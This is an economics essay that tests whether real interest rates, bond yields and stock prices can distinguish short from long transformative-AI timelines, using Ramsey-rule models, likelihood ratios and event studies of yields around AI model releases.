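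That calculation keeps ρ at 1% and attributes the low baseline yield to something else, such as fear of disasters. Adjusting ρ alone to match the baseline would not work. If AI accounts for one percentage point of the yield, the baseline is 1.95%, slightly below the 2% growth rate, so the discounted value of all future consumption would be infinite. Pricing a single bond under standard utility doesn't require that value, but recursive preferences do, because the investor compares the whole future with AI to the whole future without it.

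## Testing whether rates can tell short timelines from long ones

The last calculation turned an assumed AI premium into a date, so it can't test that assumption. An analyst can instead start with a timeline, work out the yield investors would demand if they believed it, and compare that with the yield they actually accept. This comparison can distinguish short timelines from long ones only if the yields they imply differ by more than long-term yields ordinarily move.

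### What a ten-year and a fifty-year wait do to the yield

A median wait of 10 years is short, but it is not an extreme view in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for a milestone in automated programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A wait of 50 years is close to what many economists have forecast. Chow and colleagues cite a survey in which the median economist expected human-level machine intelligence after 2070.

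A 10-year median means a 6.9% yearly chance of arrival, and a 50-year median means 1.4%. The table gives the AI yield premium on a 30-year bond for each, in percentage points, under standard utility.

| Elasticity ψ | Growth rises to 30%, 10-year wait | Growth rises to 30%, 50-year wait | Growth rises to 5%, 10-year wait | Growth rises to 5%, 50-year wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 6.85 | 1.37 | 6.06 | 1.23 |
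| 0.3 | 6.67 | 1.34 | 4.07 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 6.49 | 1.30 | 2.85 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 5.98 | 1.22 | 1.59 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 | 5.42 | 1.13 | 1.09 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 4.86 | 1.05 | 0.83 | 0.24 |

If growth is explosive, the short timeline raises real interest rates by 3.8 to 5.5 percentage points more than the long one, whatever the elasticity. If growth only rises to 5%, the difference shrinks from 4.8 points at an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.6 points at an elasticity of 2.

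The growth assumption matters even more for very short timelines. Andrews and Farboodi report that since autumn 2023 users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, have put the chance of human-level AI before 2040 above 95%. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 23% a year from now on. At ψ = 1, investors who believed this and expected human-level AI to bring explosive growth immediately would demand a premium of 18 percentage points. If they expected growth of 5% instead, they would demand 2.5 points.

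### How far real yields move for other reasons

From 2010 to 2025, the US 30-year real yield averaged 1.1%, and its yearly averages in the St. Louis Fed data had a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The 10-year real yield has a longer record and has varied more. FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* starts in 2003, and its yearly averages up to 2024 have a standard deviation of about one point. The monthly yield rose from 1.85% in September 2008 to 2.89% in November, during the financial crisis, and fell to −1.07% in August 2021.

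Yields were higher still before those records begin. A 30-year inflation-linked bond that the Treasury issued in 1999 pays a coupon of 3⅞%, according to FRED's *30-Year 3-7/8% Treasury Inflation-Indexed Bond, Due 4/15/2029*. Governments set coupons close to the market yield at the time of sale. A similar bond sold at a yield of 3.465% in October 2001, according to Tipswatch. Buyers of these bonds got yields half a point to a full point higher than today's, though hardly any of them were thinking about transformative AI.

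Other rich countries have had swings as large. Rachel puts the natural rate in advanced economies at more than 7% in the early 1980s and between 0% and 1.2% now. The −2.4% yield at Britain's 50-year sale in 2021 was far below the average yields of 1.32% and 1.69% on its inflation-linked debt in the UK Debt Management Office's *Quarterly Review April* (2026), although those averages cover bonds of all maturities. The Bank of England's *What were the drivers of UK long-term interest rates in 2025?* attributes most of that year's movement in long rates to real term premiums.

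A standard deviation from 16 yearly averages is less reliable than one from 16 independent observations, because yields that are high one year tend to be high the next. In a column for VoxEU, Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing estimate that half of any departure from the long-run trend disappears within one to six years, depending on the country. At that speed, 16 years of data contain about as much information about the average level as one to five independent observations. An analyst should therefore allow for wider swings than the 0.7 points in the recent data.

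### From a gap in yields to a likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing today's yield if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Here a ratio of 5 means that a 2.95% yield is five times as likely if investors expect a 50-year wait as if they expect a 10-year one. A reader who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should then give the 50-year one a probability of five sixths.

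The calculation needs a guess at what the yield would be without AI, and that guess can't be based on today's yield. A reasonable central guess is 1.95%. The 10-year yield averaged 2% from 2003 to 2008, the 30-year yield has averaged 1.1% since 2010, and yields at the 1999 and 2001 sales were well above both averages. Chow and colleagues' model gives 2.8%.

The spread around that center matters a great deal. With a normal distribution and a standard deviation of one point, explosive growth at ψ = 1 gives a ratio of about 240,000. Nobody should believe that on the strength of a few decades of bond prices. Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a bell curve with fatter tails, is more cautious. It gives a yield that misses its expected value by z points a relative likelihood of

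L = (1 + z²/4)^(−5/2)

Under this distribution, the yield without AI has a 50% chance of being between 1.2% and 2.7% and a 95% chance of being between −0.8% and 4.7%.

With moderate acceleration and ψ = 0.5, a 10-year wait adds 2.85 percentage points to the 1.95% baseline, for an expected yield of 4.80%. A 50-year wait implies 2.66%. The actual yield is 2.95%, so the 10-year prediction is 1.85 points too high and the 50-year prediction is 0.29 points too low. The relative likelihoods are 0.21 for the 10-year wait and 0.95 for the 50-year wait, a ratio of 4.5 in favor of the longer wait.

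| Elasticity ψ | Ratio for long over short, growth rises to 30% | Ratio for long over short, growth rises to 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 260 | 140 |
| 0.3 | 230 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 140 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 83 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 48 | 0.7 |

The evidence in the middle column would persuade almost anyone who trusts the model. In the right-hand column, today's yield is strong evidence against a short wait at ψ = 0.3 and no evidence either way at ψ = 1. Above ψ = 1, it slightly favors the short wait, because the yield is one percentage point above the baseline and a 50-year wait explains less of that gap than a short wait does.

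### Averaging over the elasticity

Because ψ is unknown, the ratios have to be combined, but averaging them gives the wrong answer. For moderate acceleration, the ratios are 56 at ψ = 0.2, 2.7 at 0.6 and 0.8 at 1.5. With the earlier weights of a quarter, a half and a quarter, their average is about 16. Almost all of that comes from ψ = 0.2, where the short timeline fits the data very poorly.

A believer in short timelines doesn't have to accept that elasticity. The right method is to average the likelihoods separately for each timeline and then divide:

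| | Growth rises to 30% | Growth rises to 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average likelihood, 10-year wait | 0.006 | 0.42 |
| Average likelihood, 50-year wait | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Ratio for long over short | 150 | 2.1 |

For moderate acceleration, a reader who started with even odds would end up assigning 68% to the long wait. This modest shift depends on the baseline. If yields without AI center on 1.1%, their average since 2010, the ratio falls to 0.8, and today's yield very slightly favors the short wait. If they center on today's yield of 2.95%, the ratio rises to 4.2. The ratio for explosive growth stays between 57 and 150 in all these cases.

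The same arithmetic also updates beliefs about ψ. If investors expect moderate acceleration with a median wait of 10 years, the weight on ψ = 1.5 should rise from 25% to 59%, and the weight on ψ = 0.2 should fall to 1%. Someone convinced that the market has priced in AI arriving soon should therefore also believe that the elasticity is fairly high, roughly the value finance economists use.

Growth after AI is also uncertain. Suppose a reader initially assigns a 25% probability to each combination of short or long timelines and explosive or moderate growth. Today's yield changes those probabilities as follows.

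| What investors expect | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10-year wait, growth of 30% | 25% | 0.3% |
| 10-year wait, growth of 5% | 25% | 19% |
| 50-year wait, growth of 30% | 25% | 42% |
| 50-year wait, growth of 5% | 25% | 39% |

The evidence from real interest rates is overwhelming against AI that arrives soon and causes explosive growth, but much weaker against AI that arrives soon and greatly benefits the economy without causing explosive growth. Overall, it shifts the odds toward long timelines by a factor of about four.

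These odds are about what investors expect, but a reader probably cares more about when AI will arrive. Commenters on the forum post by Chow and colleagues disagreed about whether investors' expectations are much evidence of that. One argued that traders have no probability of transformative AI in mind, so prices can't reveal it. Another replied that arguments about AI are public and plenty of people have an incentive to think about them. A third pointed out that Jane Street, a trading firm with many staff who know these arguments, doesn't make bets on interest rates that take years to pay off.

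The calculation can include the possibility that investors ignore AI, in which case yields contain no AI premium whether timelines are short or long. Giving this possibility a 50% chance cuts the ratio for explosive growth from 150 to 2.6, and even a 10% chance cuts it to about 15. For anyone who takes the possibility seriously, uncertainty about investors' attention soon matters more than uncertainty about ψ.

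### Changes in yields around AI news

Changes in yields can be studied without a baseline. From January 2023 to May 2026, the monthly change in the 30-year real yield in the St. Louis Fed data had a standard deviation of 0.13 percentage points. If investors shortened their median AI timeline from 20 years to 15 over one month, the premium at ψ = 1 would rise by 1.0 point with explosive growth and by 0.24 points with moderate acceleration. Even the smaller rise is nearly twice the standard deviation, so changes could in principle be more informative than levels.

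It is hard to tell when investors changed their minds about AI timelines. Andrews and Farboodi sorted their 30 model releases by how the Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved around each release date. The median forecast moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13. Yields fell by a statistically significant amount around the first group and moved little around the second. The result held when they dropped any single release and when they compared release dates with dates such as Federal Reserve meetings and Treasury auctions, but it weakened when they dropped certain pairs or trios of releases.

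In the bond formula, news that AI is coming sooner can only raise yields. If such news lowers them, as it seems to have done here, a low yield is poor evidence for long timelines. Yields could also have fallen because the releases changed beliefs about something other than when AI will arrive. Andrews and Farboodi note that the chance of human-level AI by 2040 rose on average even around the "slower" releases, so their sorting of releases is a rough measure of what investors learned.

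### Cotra's forecast in the model of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish

The best-known version of this test applies the Euler equation to a published forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computing power the human brain uses and when computers would match it. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2050 in the 2020 report and 2040 in a 2022 update. For their forum post, Chow and colleagues smoothed the updated forecast into a yearly chance of arrival of 2% until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052.

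They set the inverse elasticity to 1, time preference to 1% and ordinary growth to 1.8%. When transformative AI arrived, there was a 15% chance of extinction, the median estimate of the FTX Future Fund, a now-closed charitable fund. If humanity survived, growth jumped to 30%. The model gave a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, 3.1 percentage points higher than without AI. They treated that difference as the informative result because simple models are known to overpredict the level of rates.

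They then varied the timeline. A 20% chance of arrival by 2043 added 1.1 percentage points to the predicted real rate, and a 10% chance added 0.5. A median wait of ten years added 6.5 points, and a median wait of five years added 13.0. Real rates in their data had never exceeded 5%, so they wrote that markets were "decisively rejecting" arrival within about ten years.

The bond formula gives the same 6.5 and 13.0 points with the 15% chance of extinction and yearly compounding included, so it can be used to test the claim under other assumptions. The table shows the rise in the 30-year rate, in percentage points, with the 15% chance of extinction throughout.

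| Timeline | Growth of 30%, ψ = 1 (as published) | Growth of 30%, ψ = 2 | Growth up 3 points, ψ = 1 | Growth up 3 points, ψ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra's forecast | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Ten-year median | 6.5 | 5.3 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Five-year median | 13.0 | 9.5 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

Doubling the elasticity reduces the effect of a ten-year timeline on the interest rate by about a fifth, while replacing explosive growth with a three-point acceleration reduces it by two thirds. The claim that markets reject short timelines therefore depends on the assumption of 30% growth. In the last two columns, a ten-year median raises the rate by less than the roughly three-point rise in the actual 30-year yield since early 2022.

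Chow and colleagues reasonably chose 30%, since they had defined aligned transformative AI that way. Their conclusion is right for AI that meets this definition, but it doesn't apply to forecasts in which AI arrives soon and takes decades to spread through the economy.

### Can one elasticity hold for a twentyfold rise in consumption?

Ten years of 30% growth make people twenty times richer. At 2% growth the same rise takes 150 years, so no saver in any data set has experienced it. Every estimate of ψ comes from people whose consumption changed by a few percent, or at most doubled or halved for a while. Using constant-elasticity utility means assuming that the same ψ holds for changes hundreds of times larger. Andrews and Farboodi call assumptions of this kind implausible in their own simplified model.

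Most mistakes of this sort barely affect bond prices. If half of today's spending goes on necessities that people can't postpone, an elasticity of 0.5 today would rise towards 1 as people grew richer. After a twentyfold rise in spending, an extra dollar would be worth 2.6% of what it is worth now, instead of the 0.25% implied by a constant elasticity of 0.5. This makes almost no difference to today's bond price because the payment is worth very little either way. If people instead became completely satisfied and stopped valuing extra money, the premium would only rise to its ceiling of h.

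Questions about welfare are much more sensitive to the shape of utility, because they depend on the total benefit of becoming rich as well as the value of one more dollar. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which examines how much extinction risk would be acceptable in exchange for faster growth, describes its results as "extremely sensitive" to risk aversion. Its utility function also ties risk aversion to the elasticity.

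The main risk in inferring timelines from bond prices is that the value of an extra dollar might stop falling. This could happen if AI brought new goods worth buying, or if rich people always found someone worth giving money to. Suppose that at ψ = 1 a dollar never loses more than 70% of the value it would have had without AI. With explosive growth, its value reaches that floor a little over four years after arrival and stays there. The premium for a 10-year wait then drops from 6.0 points to 3.1, and the premium for a 50-year wait from 1.2 to 0.9. The likelihood ratio falls from 140 to about 6.

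With moderate acceleration and ψ = 1, the floor has no effect on a 30-year bond, because a dollar would lose only 59% of its value even if AI arrived immediately. Rates therefore seem most informative in the case that depends most on how people would behave at levels of wealth that nobody has studied.

### Why stock prices are a poor second reading

Bond yields are ambiguous when growth accelerates moderately, and stock prices don't clearly resolve the ambiguity. Although stock prices react to AI news every day, faster growth lowers them if ψ is below 1 and raises them if ψ is above 1, and the value of ψ is disputed.

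The table shows the price of a share of the whole economy as a multiple of its yearly dividend, with ρ = 3%.

| Elasticity ψ | Growth of 2% | Growth of 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 20 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 50 | 200 |

One sentence in the 2023 draft by Chow and colleagues reverses this condition, saying that faster growth lowers stock prices if the elasticity is greater than one. *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to their forum post, contains the same error. The draft's next sentence correctly says that prices would fall strongly under the British mortgage estimate of ψ = 0.1, which contradicts the reversed condition. Anyone who uses the condition as either text states it will misinterpret a stock rally driven by AI.

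According to the same appendix, John Cochrane considers a fall in stock prices the relevant case in practice. The working range for ψ is consistent with this, since three quarters of its weight is below 1. Long-run-risk models of stock prices need ψ above 1, which implies that prices would rise instead.

Combining the two markets is of limited help. Gormsen and Lazarus (2025), in *Equity Duration and Interest Rates*, split changes in real rates into changes in expected growth, changes in uncertainty and a remainder they call pure discounting, which includes shifts in patience. Only pure discounting passes one for one into the yield on stocks. They attribute 35% of the fall in American rates to pure discounting in *Interest Rates and Equity Valuations* (2026).

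Comparing real yields with stock prices could help tell growth news from other news, but only for someone who already knows the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, ψ. Suppose real yields rise and stock prices fall on the same day. An analyst who believes ψ is 0.5 can read this as news of faster growth, while one who believes it is 2 has to conclude that savers have become less patient or more worried about risk.

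The risk premium on stocks is another unknown. In the model behind Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), it rises from 6% to over 20%, even as growth speeds up. According to the Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, the 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper finds that AI has a large effect on interest rates and an ambiguous effect on this premium.

Share prices of individual AI companies are no easier to interpret. Chow and colleagues point out that the company that builds transformative AI may not be publicly traded, that some labs have promised to limit or give away their profits, and that a government might seize the technology. A company's shares can also rise sharply because investors expect it to take business from rivals, with no change in overall economic growth.

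In theory, stocks could still help detect changes in extinction risk. Andrews and Farboodi show that if two assets pay out on the same date, the probability of extinction before that date cancels out of the ratio of their prices. A higher risk of extinction would therefore lower the prices of a claim to 2050 dividends and a bond maturing in 2050 by the same proportion. If both prices fell in the same proportion after AI news, investors might be more worried about extinction. If the ratio changed, something else must have changed, such as expected dividends or the risk premium. Fear of extinction could also have risen, but the ratio wouldn't reveal that.

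## Checking assumptions that no choice of elasticity can repair

Under the Ramsey rule, real yields rise when investors become more confident that AI will speed up growth. The elasticity ψ determines the size of the rise, but yields rise for any positive ψ. Yet long-term real yields have tended to fall around releases of new AI models. If those falls reflect how investors react to AI news, inferences from yields to timelines may have the wrong sign, and a better estimate of ψ would not fix that.

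### What happened to yields around 30 model releases

Andrews and Farboodi used 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. They followed yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after it, then repeated this with 15 days on either side. The longer windows overlap because together they contain 1,830 trading days, while the whole period has only about 800. They therefore regressed each day's change in yields on the day's distance from every nearby release, and summed the coefficients to get the average path of yields around a release.

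To see whether chance could produce such a fall, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, matching the number of real releases in each year. In the shorter window, the fall in the 10-year real yield had a p-value of 0.01, meaning that random dates would produce a change this extreme about 1% of the time. In the longer window, the p-value was 0.08. After a correction for testing many maturities at once, the p-values for all the bonds together were 0.04 in the shorter window and 0.13 in the longer one. A second test kept the release dates fixed and shifted the yield history backward and forward by up to 199 trading days. Its corrected p-values were 0.08 and 0.15.

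The evidence is stronger for the 17 releases around which Metaculus users brought forward their forecast for general AI, with corrected p-values of 0.007 and 0.04 in the random-date test. In the shorter window, the 10-year real yield fell more around releases where the forecast moved forward more (a rank correlation of 0.61). In the longer window the correlation was only 0.22, which chance could easily explain.

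Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the average release. Andrews and Farboodi point out that outside testers sometimes had early access. The evaluation group METR, for example, received GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. But unrelated news could also cause a fall that starts two or three weeks early, which is Christensen and Rudebusch's main objection to long windows.

Christensen and Rudebusch used three-day windows around 26 of the same releases. They also corrected the date of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from January 30, 2025 to December 11, 2024, based on Google's records. The wrong date had put the actual release outside even the longer window, but the earlier result holds when any single event is dropped. On the 75 trading days in their windows, the 10-year real yield fell by an average of 0.013 percentage points a day, while on other days it rose slightly. The fall was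 nearly 0.04 points per release, compared with about 0.1 in the longer windows.

The short windows are less exposed to other news and still show a fall, so the sign looks fairly credible. But the statistical support is modest, since only one of the four estimates of r* fell significantly at the 5% level. The estimates also fell by an average of 0.23 points around Federal Reserve meetings, almost as much as the 0.28 around AI releases, although r* rose over the period as a whole. The rise therefore came mostly on ordinary days, which makes a fall on one chosen set of days less remarkable.

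### The beliefs that would explain the fall

If expected growth were the only thing that changed, the fall in yields would imply a cut in growth forecasts proportional to ψ. Andrews and Farboodi assume an inverse elasticity of 2, or ψ = 0.5, to get their figure of 0.049 points per release. The underlying fall in forward rates is 0.098 points, so the cut at any other elasticity is 0.098 × ψ. They multiply their figure by 30 to get a total, which assumes investors did not reverse these changes between releases. The last column of the table applies the same conversion to the total fall of 0.28 points in r*.

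| Elasticity ψ | Cut in expected growth per release, in points | Total over 30 releases | Total implied by the fall in r* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 2.9 | 0.28 |
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 4.4 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 5.9 | 0.56 |

At ψ = 2, an investor who expected 2% growth before ChatGPT would now expect consumption to shrink by almost 4% a year, which nobody expects. A low elasticity implies a total fall in expected growth that sounds possible, but investors would still have to treat unexpectedly fast AI progress as bad news about consumption.

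A lower chance of extinction or limitless abundance doesn't explain the fall well either. Whatever ψ is, the yearly chance would have to drop by 2.9 percentage points in total, so investors would have had to put it at 2.9% or more in November 2022, when few of them thought about AI. Andrews and Farboodi also have evidence against this as the only cause. Such a change should affect ordinary and inflation-linked Treasury bonds of the same maturity equally, but at long maturities the ordinary bonds gained relative to the inflation-linked ones, which looks more like lower expected inflation.

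The totals from the shorter windows are easier to believe. But the lack of a natural explanation in the simple model is a reason to look at models in which good news about AI lowers yields.

### When the gains bypass bondholders

The growth rate in the Ramsey rule is the growth of the bondholder's own consumption. This matches aggregate consumption growth if everyone shares proportionally in the gains, but if AI replaces most workers, the difference between the two could matter more than anything else in the formula.

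In Maresca's 2026 model, the safe rate is near zero when growth is 11%. Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes the explanation that people who live on their wages and can't buy risky assets save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". Because they can save only in safe assets, they bid up the price of those assets. Maresca's abstract, reprinted by Marginal Revolution, describes the effect on yields as negative but muted at every maturity, even when AI spreads very fast.

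The bond formula can show roughly what effect the elasticity has in such a world. Suppose AI has a 3% chance of arriving each year. In one case, its arrival raises bondholders' consumption growth from 2% to 5%. In the other, that growth falls to zero because the gains go to shareholders. The table gives the AI premium on a 30-year bond, in percentage points, under standard utility.

| Elasticity ψ | Bondholders' growth rises to 5% | Bondholders' growth falls to zero | Even odds of each |
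| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.45 | −1.68 | −0.47 |
| 1 | 0.86 | −0.76 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.47 | −0.36 | 0.03 |

A low elasticity magnifies the premium whether it is positive or negative. The premium has a ceiling because AI can at most make a bond's payment worthless, but it has no floor because there is no limit on how valuable the payment can become. At ψ = 0.1, the middle column would show −13 points, but people would start hoarding goods or land long before yields fell that far.

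The right-hand column poses the biggest problem for inferring a timeline. At ψ = 1, an investor who thinks AI is as likely to leave them behind as to enrich them will demand almost no premium, and no yearly chance of arrival, however high, makes that premium positive. A low yield would then be compatible with AI arriving next year.

The best reply is that the winners can trade bonds too. Someone who expects to become far richer should want to borrow from frightened workers at a rate near zero, and that borrowing should push the rate up. For the rate to stay at zero, something must stop the winners from borrowing. Risk could stop them, since Maresca's premium on shares rises above 20%, but it would have to be enormous. With consumption growth of 11%, ρ = 1% and ψ = 0.5, the Ramsey rate is 23%, and precautionary saving cancels that only if the winners' yearly consumption growth has a standard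 deviation of about 34 percentage points, compared with about two for national consumption today. With a risk aversion of 10, set separately from ψ, 13 points would be enough. Limits on borrowing, which already constrain anyone without collateral, could also help keep the rate down.

According to Andrews and Farboodi, Daniel Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. This fits the idea that the distribution of gains matters, because open models might spread the gains more widely. But open models might also differ in other ways, since many came from China and their releases carried news about competition.

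### Rich savers and safer government debt

Interest rates can fall even if everyone gains from AI. In a 2026 model by Ricardo Caballero, which Andrews and Farboodi summarize, an AI boom mostly enriches households that save a larger share of their income as they grow wealthier. Their extra saving lowers interest rates, and lower rates support high share prices and more investment in AI.

Under constant-elasticity utility, rich people have no such habit, so the model needs another reason to save. The simplest is that people value wealth for its own sake, perhaps for security or status. The Ramsey rule then becomes

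r = ρ + g/ψ − v

where v is the yearly benefit of holding one more dollar, measured against the benefit of spending it. If growth rises from 2% to 5% at ψ = 0.5, the term g/ψ rises by six points. Rates stay where they were if v also rises by six points, so that the household would give up six cents of spending a year merely to own another dollar. At ψ = 2, a rise of 1.5 cents is enough. The higher the elasticity, the more easily a modest taste for wealth can cancel the effect of growth.

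Both this model and Maresca's struggle to explain the event evidence. They rely on gains to shareholders, so good AI news should raise share prices and lower yields on the same days. But Andrews and Farboodi found that the S&P 500 and the shares of Nvidia, which makes the chips most AI labs use, mostly behaved around releases as they did on random dates. Investors may have expected the gains to go to unlisted firms, but that is a guess.

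Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron offer a different explanation in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, arguing that Treasury investors are betting on productivity growth whether they know it or not. The government repays its debt from taxes minus spending, and given the American tax code and the composition of spending, faster growth improves the budget a great deal. Good AI news therefore makes Treasury bonds safer, so their yields should fall even if the rate on a perfectly safe loan rises.

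Wachter and Wachter (2026) quantify this effect in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. If AI adds two percentage points to growth and the gap between spending and taxes stays the same, American government debt after 30 years would be about 65% of GDP, down from roughly 120% now. They estimate that lower default risk could offset 0.2 to 0.4 points of the rise in the safe rate. That would remove about half or more of the 0.47-point premium for moderate acceleration at ψ = 2, but less than a third of the corresponding premium at ψ = 0.5.

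The evidence for this explanation is mixed. If AI releases made the government less likely to default, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases to lower term premiums, which safer debt could explain. Safer debt would not explain the fall in r*, which Christensen and Rudebusch estimate after removing term premiums. They leave the cause open and note that neither saving rates nor professional inflation forecasts clearly support any of the proposed explanations.

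### Expected growth of 7% and half a point on the safe rate

Wachter and Wachter make the simplest challenge, which doesn't depend on inequality or default risk. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and are forecast to invest $755 billion in 2026. Wachter and Wachter calculate that for this to be worthwhile, productivity in the AI sector must have risen by a factor of about 2.7. They then assume that further jumps of the same size are possible and estimate the chance of one from share prices. The S&P 500's dividend yield is about 1%, so if investors require a real return of 8%, dividends must grow by 7% a year, which corresponds to a 4% yearly chance of another jump.

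This growth estimate depends heavily on the required return, which is the sum of the 2.7% real yield on 30-year bonds and an assumed 5% premium for shares. Lowering that premium by one percentage point lowers expected growth by the same amount. The companies may also be wrong. Wachter and Wachter mention the fiber-optic boom of the late 1990s, when firms built far more capacity than customers wanted.

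Their economy grows at 2.5% without AI. If growth were certain to be 7% instead, the Ramsey rule at ψ = 1 would put the safe rate 4.5 points higher. In their model, with risk aversion of 3, the rate rises by only half a point, from 3.63% to 4.16%, when AI already dominates the economy and a jump raises consumption by 93%. While AI is still 8% of output, the safe rate rises by less than 0.2 points.

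The gap again comes from averaging over years with and without a jump, and from risk-averse investors who hold bonds as insurance against a long run without one. Wachter and Wachter's formula covers only ψ = 1, but the same recursive preferences give the effect for any elasticity. If consumption is multiplied by B with yearly probability p, the safe rate changes by

−ln(1 − p + p·B^(−γ)) + [(γ − 1/ψ)/(γ − 1)] · ln(1 − p + p·B^(1−γ))

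The first term is positive, because a payment is worth less after a jump. The second measures the demand for insurance and is negative whenever risk aversion γ is above both 1 and 1/ψ. The table applies the formula to their 4% chance of a 93% jump and gives the change in the safe rate in percentage points.

| Elasticity ψ | Standard utility (γ = 1/ψ) | γ = 3 | γ = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.98 | 2.02 | 0.46 |
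| 1 | 1.95 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | 1.43 | 0.04 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 1.13 | −0.21 | −0.22 |

Once risk aversion is separate from the elasticity, the elasticity can affect whether the prospect of AI booms raises or lowers the safe rate. With ψ = 1.5 and γ = 10, values finance economists use to explain share prices, the prospect slightly lowers the rate, as the event studies seem to show. Larger booms don't restore the increase. If consumption rose by the full factor of 2.7, the rate would rise by 0.36 points at ψ = 1 and γ = 3, less than the 0.53 for the 93% jump, because a bond's payout is worth even less to its owner after a larger boom.

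Ruling out such preferences would require showing that bond buyers are not very risk-averse, but low risk aversion is hard to reconcile with how much more shares have returned than bonds.

### A race to own the machines

The competition for wealth in Maresca's 2025 model has the opposite effect. In the model, a household that is 10% richer than its neighbors when AI arrives gets a 10% larger share of the income from AI labor.

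Owning capital raises a household's share of AI labor, while holding bonds does not. Every household therefore wants to borrow to buy capital, and the interest rate rises until doing so is no longer attractive. Because all households behave the same way, none gains a larger share than the others. With ψ = 1, growth of 30% after arrival and a timeline based on Cotra's forecasts, the 30-year rate is 12.2%, compared with 7.2% when wealth brings no extra share of AI labor. With a Metaculus timeline, the rates are 12.5% and 5.7%. Competition for wealth adds five to seven percentage points at an unchanged elasticity, which is more than the whole working range of ψ adds when explosive growth has a 3% chance of arriving each year.

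The model also predicts that households initially save about 80% of output, which Maresca admits is extreme. Real households could not save that much after paying for rent and groceries. Still, if even a tenth of the model's effect on interest rates were real, an analyst who ignored it would attribute half a percentage point or more to a shorter timeline when it came from competition.

People rush to save in both models, but rates rise in one and fall in the other because people can buy different assets. In the 2025 model, everyone can buy a claim on the machines, so bonds have to pay more to attract buyers. In the later model, workers can buy only safe assets, so their saving pushes rates down. Blockworks quotes Maresca's view that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". Most households fall between the two models, since they can buy some shares through a pension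 but can't borrow at the government's rate to buy more.

### New goods and richer neighbors

So far, the value of an extra dollar has fallen as people got richer. Marginal Revolution's objection that growth is not one thing challenges this directly. Suppose people buy many kinds of goods in equal amounts, and an extra dollar becomes less valuable only when they have more of each. If all growth consists of new kinds of goods, nobody ever has more of the old ones, and a dollar keeps its value. Only growth in the quantity of each good then enters the Ramsey rule:

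r = ρ + (g − n)/ψ

where n is the part of growth that comes from new goods. If half of AI's extra growth comes from new goods, the effect on rates is the same as if ψ had doubled. At ψ = 1 and with a 3% yearly chance of arrival, the premium for moderate acceleration drops from 0.86 to 0.47 points, and the premium for explosive growth from 2.62 to 2.22. If all of the extra growth comes from new goods, the premium is zero at every elasticity.

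Philip Trammell, whose *New Products and Long-term Welfare* (2024) studies this kind of growth, thinks the point weakens the argument from interest rates without refuting it, which seems right. To cancel the effect completely, new goods would have to appear as fast as output grows, and a thirtyfold increase in the variety of things worth buying is hard to imagine even with very capable AI. But even one new good could lower real rates. If people expected AI to produce an expensive treatment that adds decades of healthy life, they would have a strong reason to save for it now.

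Comparisons with other people, which economists call external habit, have a more surprising effect. Suppose a household cares partly about its own consumption and partly about the ratio of its consumption to everyone else's. Let a be the weight on the comparison, from 0 to 1. The Ramsey rule becomes

r = ρ + g·[(1 − a)/ψ + a]

The multiplier on growth is an average of 1/ψ and 1. If people care only about how they compare with their neighbors, one point of growth raises the real rate by one point, whatever ψ is. An extra dollar still loses value as everyone gets richer, because it buys a smaller percentage lead over the neighbors. Real rates stay flat only in some versions, for example if people care about the gap in dollars and that gap never widens.

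Concern with relative position could explain some of the disagreement over ψ. A British family deciding how much to borrow at a mortgage notch takes its neighbors' spending as given, so its behavior reveals ψ. When the whole country grows, the neighbors get richer too. A family with ψ = 0.1 that cares only about its relative position would be consistent with a real rate of 3% when ρ is 1% and growth is 2%, where the ordinary rule gives 21%. Nobody has measured the strength of this concern, *a*, well enough to use the formula, but any positive value moves the effect of growth on rates towards what it would be at ψ = 1.

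### Why believers in short timelines may not move the market

The remaining assumption is that informed traders would correct bond prices that ignored AI. Economists call the obstacles to such corrections the limits of arbitrage, and AI creates unusual ones.

A trader who expects extinction can bet that yields will rise, but the bet pays only if other investors change their minds before everyone dies. A trader who expects explosive growth will profit from the same bet, but soon won't need the money. Chow and colleagues also suggest borrowing at low rates and spending the money now, which works in both cases because the borrower will be dead or rich when repayment is due. Few people can borrow much this way, because banks lend against income and houses rather than forecasts, and at rates above the government's.

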